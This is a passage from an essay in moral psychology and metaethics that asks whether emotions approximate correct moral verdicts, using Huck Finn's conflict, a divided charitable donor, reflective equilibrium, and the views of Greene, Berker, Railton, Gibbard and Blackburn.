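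Wei Dai concluded that people do not have a utility function and must construct one if they want it. Since that takes a great deal of deliberation, why should emotion guide the deliberation at all? Jack thought that nobody could detach herself from her emotions, and that anyone who seemed to had hidden them in her abstract reasons. The convert's case gives Jack some support, because it is hard to see why he would want to do the most good unless he cared about other people. His conflict may be between two kinds of caring, only one of which is backed by an argument.

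### What would the mistake be?

Conflict alone does not refute the heuristics reply, since a heuristic will sometimes disagree with careful reasoning even when both have the same target. But defenders of the reply have to say what that target is. If emotion is a good approximation, its verdict matches the target in most of the cases a person meets. When her emotion and her explicit reasoning favour different verdicts, at least one of them misses the target, and we can't tell which until someone specifies the target.

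| What sets the target | Who is mistaken on the river | Difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Explicit reasoning | Huck's sympathy | Most people think his sympathy was right |
| Emotion | Huck's reasoning | Reasoning could never correct an emotion |
| Something else | It depends on what that is | Until someone specifies it, so is the error |

A defender of explicit reasoning will reply that Huck started from a false premise about property, and that with better premises his reasoning would have agreed with his sympathy. But those premises would have to include the claim that Jim's interests matter as much as Miss Watson's. If people accept that claim because they sympathise with others, emotion helps to set the target. If they accept it on other grounds, the defender needs a moral theory that supplies those grounds, and psychology will not provide one.

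We can also improve the second option by making the target what a person would feel if she were calm, knew all the facts and had nothing to gain. Reasoning could then correct an emotion by supplying facts, much as Jack described, but it could not correct a feeling that remained once she knew them all. On this view, a slave owner who knew everything about Jim's life and felt nothing for him would be making no mistake.

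Some of the computational models name an independent target, such as the bargain that everyone affected would accept. This target favours Huck's sympathy, since Jim would never agree to be handed back, but only if Jim counts as a party to the bargain, which the town denied. The theory therefore assumes an answer to the question that divided Huck. It may still be a good theory, but someone who accepts it has taken a side in ethics.

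This challenge applies only to people who say that emotional verdicts are approximately right. An algorithm could still produce those verdicts if T did not exist.

### Letting the systems compete

Perhaps the mind needs only a rule for choosing between its systems, not a common target. Nathaniel Daw, Yael Niv and Peter Dayan proposed such a rule in 2005 for habits and planning. Each system estimates how much reward an action will bring and how uncertain that estimate is. The more certain system then controls what the person does. Habit tends to take control after long practice, and planning in new situations.

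A rule of this kind could explain why Huck lies to the slave hunters and why the convert keeps to his plan only on some days. Unlike a single utility function, it could also explain how reasoning sometimes overrides emotion and sometimes fails to.

But the rule does not show which system should have prevailed. In the original proposal, "uncertain" means uncertain about reward, and the reward is something an experimenter can deliver, such as food. Huck would have earned praise from his neighbours, and perhaps money, for turning Jim in. If those were the rewards, a well-calibrated system would have favoured handing Jim over. It would have favoured protecting him only if we counted Jim's freedom as the reward, and then we would be choosing the target ourselves.

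### Greene, Berker and Railton

Joshua Greene thinks we can sometimes tell which intuitions to distrust without first agreeing on a moral theory. In *Beyond Point-and-Shoot Morality* (2014), he compares the mind to a camera with automatic settings and a manual mode. The automatic settings work well in the situations they were made for. Likewise, moral emotions should be reliable for problems that evolution, culture or our own experience has prepared us for, and unreliable for new ones. Greene says it would be a "cognitive miracle" if people had good instincts about problems nobody had faced before.

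This advice works quite well for the convert. People have only recently been able to give money to strangers on another continent, so he has some reason to doubt that the strength of his feelings shows where his money will do most good. The advice is less helpful for Huck. His sympathy came from weeks of living with Jim, but his town's beliefs about slavery had generations of practice behind them. Twain recalled that when he was a schoolboy, nobody around him questioned slavery and local preachers taught that God approved of it. Long practice had adapted those beliefs well to the terrible purpose of keeping slavery going.

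Selim Berker had criticised Greene's earlier arguments in *The Normative Insignificance of Neuroscience* (2009). He pointed out that ethics, unlike probability, has no agreed answers against which to check a heuristic for errors. Greene had also argued that some intuitions respond to morally irrelevant features, such as whether the harm is up close and personal. Berker replied that we decide which features are relevant by thinking about morality, and that once we have decided, the brain scans add nothing to the argument.

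Berker is right that the argument needs a moral premise, and Greene accepts this in his later paper. But experiments can still show people what influences their verdicts. A woman may be sure that muscular force makes no moral difference and not know that it affects her verdict on the footbridge case. When she finds out, she has a reason to reconsider the verdict, and she could not have found that reason by reflection alone. The standard she corrects herself by is her own moral judgment that force makes no difference.

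Railton, who defended the students' intuition about Julie and Mark, is more optimistic. In *The Affective Dog and Its Rational Tale* (2014), he argues that feelings belong to a flexible learning system that also tracks other people's states of mind. On this view, Huck's sympathy, drawn from many small acts of kindness and trust, could be better evidence about Jim than anything Huck had learned at home about property.

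A critic might accept this about sympathy but reply that Huck's conscience was learned as well. Twain wrote that early education can train a conscience to approve "any wild thing you want it to approve". Jim's reactions shaped Huck's sympathy, and the approval of white adults shaped his conscience, much as punishment could teach a child to feel bad about honesty. Most of us trust Jim's reactions more on this question, and we have good reasons to, but they are moral reasons. Railton has shown how an intuition could be well informed and open to correction, but he has not given a target that the people of Huck's town would have accepted.

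### Adjusting principles and intuitions to each other

The woman who reconsiders her verdict on the footbridge is seeking what philosophers call reflective equilibrium. Nelson Goodman described the method for logic in the 1950s, and John Rawls named it and made it famous in ethics with *A Theory of Justice* (1971). We start with judgments about particular cases and look for principles that explain them. When a judgment and a principle conflict, we revise whichever we are less willing to keep, and continue until they fit. Emotion and reasoning both contribute, and neither automatically overrides the other.

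In *Computational Ethics* (2022), Edmond Awad and colleagues proposed a computational version of reflective equilibrium, both to describe human moral judgment and to design AI systems. Their method is to state moral principles formally, compare their implications with models of people's judgments, and revise each in light of the other. In *Making Reflective Equilibrium Precise* (2021), Claus Beisbart, Gregor Betz and Georg Brun score a combination of principles and judgments by a weighted sum of three measures: how well the principles account for the judgments, how simple and far-reaching the principles are, and how faithful the judgments are to the ones the person started with.

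A simplified example shows how this could apply to the convert. Suppose he starts with ten judgments, and the principle "give where it does the most good" fits all of them except the judgment that he ought to support the puppies. If he keeps the principle and drops that judgment, he scores 1 for account, 1 for simplicity and 0.9 for faithfulness. If he adds an exception for puppies instead, he scores 1 for account, 0.5 for simplicity and 1 for faithfulness. With equal weights, dropping the judgment scores 2.9 and adding the exception scores 2.5. The exception scores higher only if faithfulness gets more than five times the weight of simplicity.

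Wei Dai had raised this choice of weights with Jack, asking whether a moral theory should just fit a person's emotions as closely as possible or whether simplicity should count too. Jack answered that it depends on what the theory is for, and that simplicity seems less important once we see that we are describing what we value rather than discovering facts. The formula makes their disagreement precise but does not resolve it.

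An emotion can approximate a result that it helps to produce without any circularity. If three thermometers read 19, 20 and 24 degrees, their average is 21. Each reading contributes to the average and also approximates it, with errors of −2, −1 and +3. A feeling could approximate a person's reflective equilibrium in the same sense. A defender of the reply could plausibly claim that this equilibrium is the best candidate for a target that they know how to state without choosing a moral theory.

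Averaging three readings gives a single number, but moral reflection may not lead to a single equilibrium. Wei Dai imagined a superintelligent psychologist with two text files. Reading one would lead a person to set her emotions aside and look for values by abstract reasoning. Reading the other would lead her to build a theory on her emotions. If both are possible, it is unclear which result her present feelings are supposed to approximate. Another contributor, cousin_it, added that if the person could see now the morality she would eventually reach, she might find it abhorrent.

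The outcome also depends on the starting point. If Huck had given enough weight to his town's principles, he might have reached a perfectly coherent outlook in which he gave Jim up. A believer in moral facts can say that this equilibrium would have been false. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith points out that people who see ethics as deciding what to do, rather than discovering moral facts, have no obvious reason to systematise their intuitions. They can answer that inconsistent policies defeat each other. For example, a donor who funds a cause one year and undermines it the next achieves neither aim. This gives them a reason to be coherent, but not to prefer one coherent outlook to another.

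### If judging is feeling, what opposes the feeling?

Conflict is also awkward for non-cognitivists, especially those who equate judging an act wrong with having a feeling about it. Huck's case may fit this view quite well, since his conflict could be between two feelings, sympathy for Jim and guilt about Miss Watson. A better test is an example that Majeed takes from Julien Deonna and Fabrice Teroni, in which Mary is convinced that she has done nothing wrong but is overwhelmed by guilt. Guilt is her strongest feeling, and her judgment may be quite calm. If her judgment were her feeling, she would be judging that she had done wrong.

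Gibbard avoids this result because he separates the judgment from the feelings it calls for. On the version of his view in *Wise Choices, Apt Feelings* (1990), Mary accepts norms on which guilt is unwarranted, but she feels guilty anyway. In terms of Gibbard's sets, every system of norms that her judgment allows rules out the guilt she feels. She then resembles someone who breaks a rule she accepts, which fits Benbaji's comparison with weakness of will.

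Gibbard also distinguishes accepting a norm from being in its grip. In Stanley Milgram's 1960s experiments, an experimenter told participants to give another person what they believed were increasingly severe electric shocks. In the best-known version, about two-thirds continued to the end, many of them in obvious distress. Gibbard suggests that such people accept a norm against hurting others but are in the grip of norms of cooperation and politeness. Huck could likewise be in the grip of his town's norms while starting to accept better ones.

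A problem for Gibbard's account is that acceptance begins to look rather like belief. People accept norms partly by being ready to defend them in discussion, and they revise them in response to arguments. Critics can reasonably ask why acceptance is an attitude rather than a belief. Gibbard answers that accepting a norm tends to guide what people do and feel. But that guidance failed in Mary's case, and recalcitrant emotions are possible only if it can fail.

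Blackburn relies on attitudes toward other attitudes. In *Ruling Passions* (1998), he describes a staircase that starts with simple likes and dislikes. Further up, a person is hostile to an action, wants others to share this hostility, and disapproves of those who do not. She can also have such attitudes toward her own feelings. Mary sees her guilt as something to get rid of, and someone who thinks her morality moves her too much disapproves of her own scruples. This gives Blackburn an answer to torekp that Jack's simpler model lacks.

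Being higher on the staircase does not make an attitude wiser, though. Huck looks down on his own sympathy and says he "warn't man enough" to give Jim up, but most readers reject this higher attitude. Blackburn can explain this without appealing to moral facts. When readers say that Huck's sympathy was the better guide, they express approval of it and disapproval of the conscience that opposed it.

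Non-cognitivists can thus define the target, T(x), as whatever verdict the person assessing the case endorses after reflection. Anyone who calls an emotion mistaken is comparing it with that verdict, so the error can be calculated once the assessor's verdicts are known. But "Huck's sympathy was approximately right" then becomes partly a moral remark, which no experiment on Huck could establish. A non-cognitivist can accept the heuristics reply in this form, but not as neutral psychology.

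### Two scores for one donor

We can describe the convert's divided state with a formula that uses two rankings and a rule for combining them. A single consistent ranking would not be enough, because it cannot put the puppies both above and below another charity. Suppose he is choosing between the puppies and a charity that distributes malaria nets. The scores below are invented, and the last two columns weight them by how much influence his reasoning has in each place.

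| Charity | Reasoning | Feeling | At his desk (70% reasoning) | At the animal shelter (20% reasoning) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Malaria nets | 10 | 2 | 7.6 | 3.6 |
| Lost puppies | 1 | 8 | 3.1 | 6.6 |

He gives to the nets when he plans his budget at home and to the puppies when he visits the shelter. Reasoning prevails whenever its weight is above 40%. Wei Dai suggested a roughly similar model, in which emotions express the utility function of the main part of the brain, and a side module with its own rules can sometimes override it.

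We could still fit his choices with one function by redescribing the options, as with the mother's coin toss, so that "puppies, at the shelter" gets a higher score than "nets, at the shelter". But that function would fit equally well a man who happily changes his priorities as he moves about, whereas the convert thinks, even at the shelter, that he ought to be giving to the nets. To represent this difference, the model has to output both what he does and what he judges he ought to do in each case, which an algorithm can do.

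The weights are harder to find than the scores. If tiredness, company and photographs of puppies shift them in a regular way, we could measure the shifts and predict his next donation. Otherwise the model has the same weakness as Crockett's votes, which a theorist can adjust after seeing the choice.
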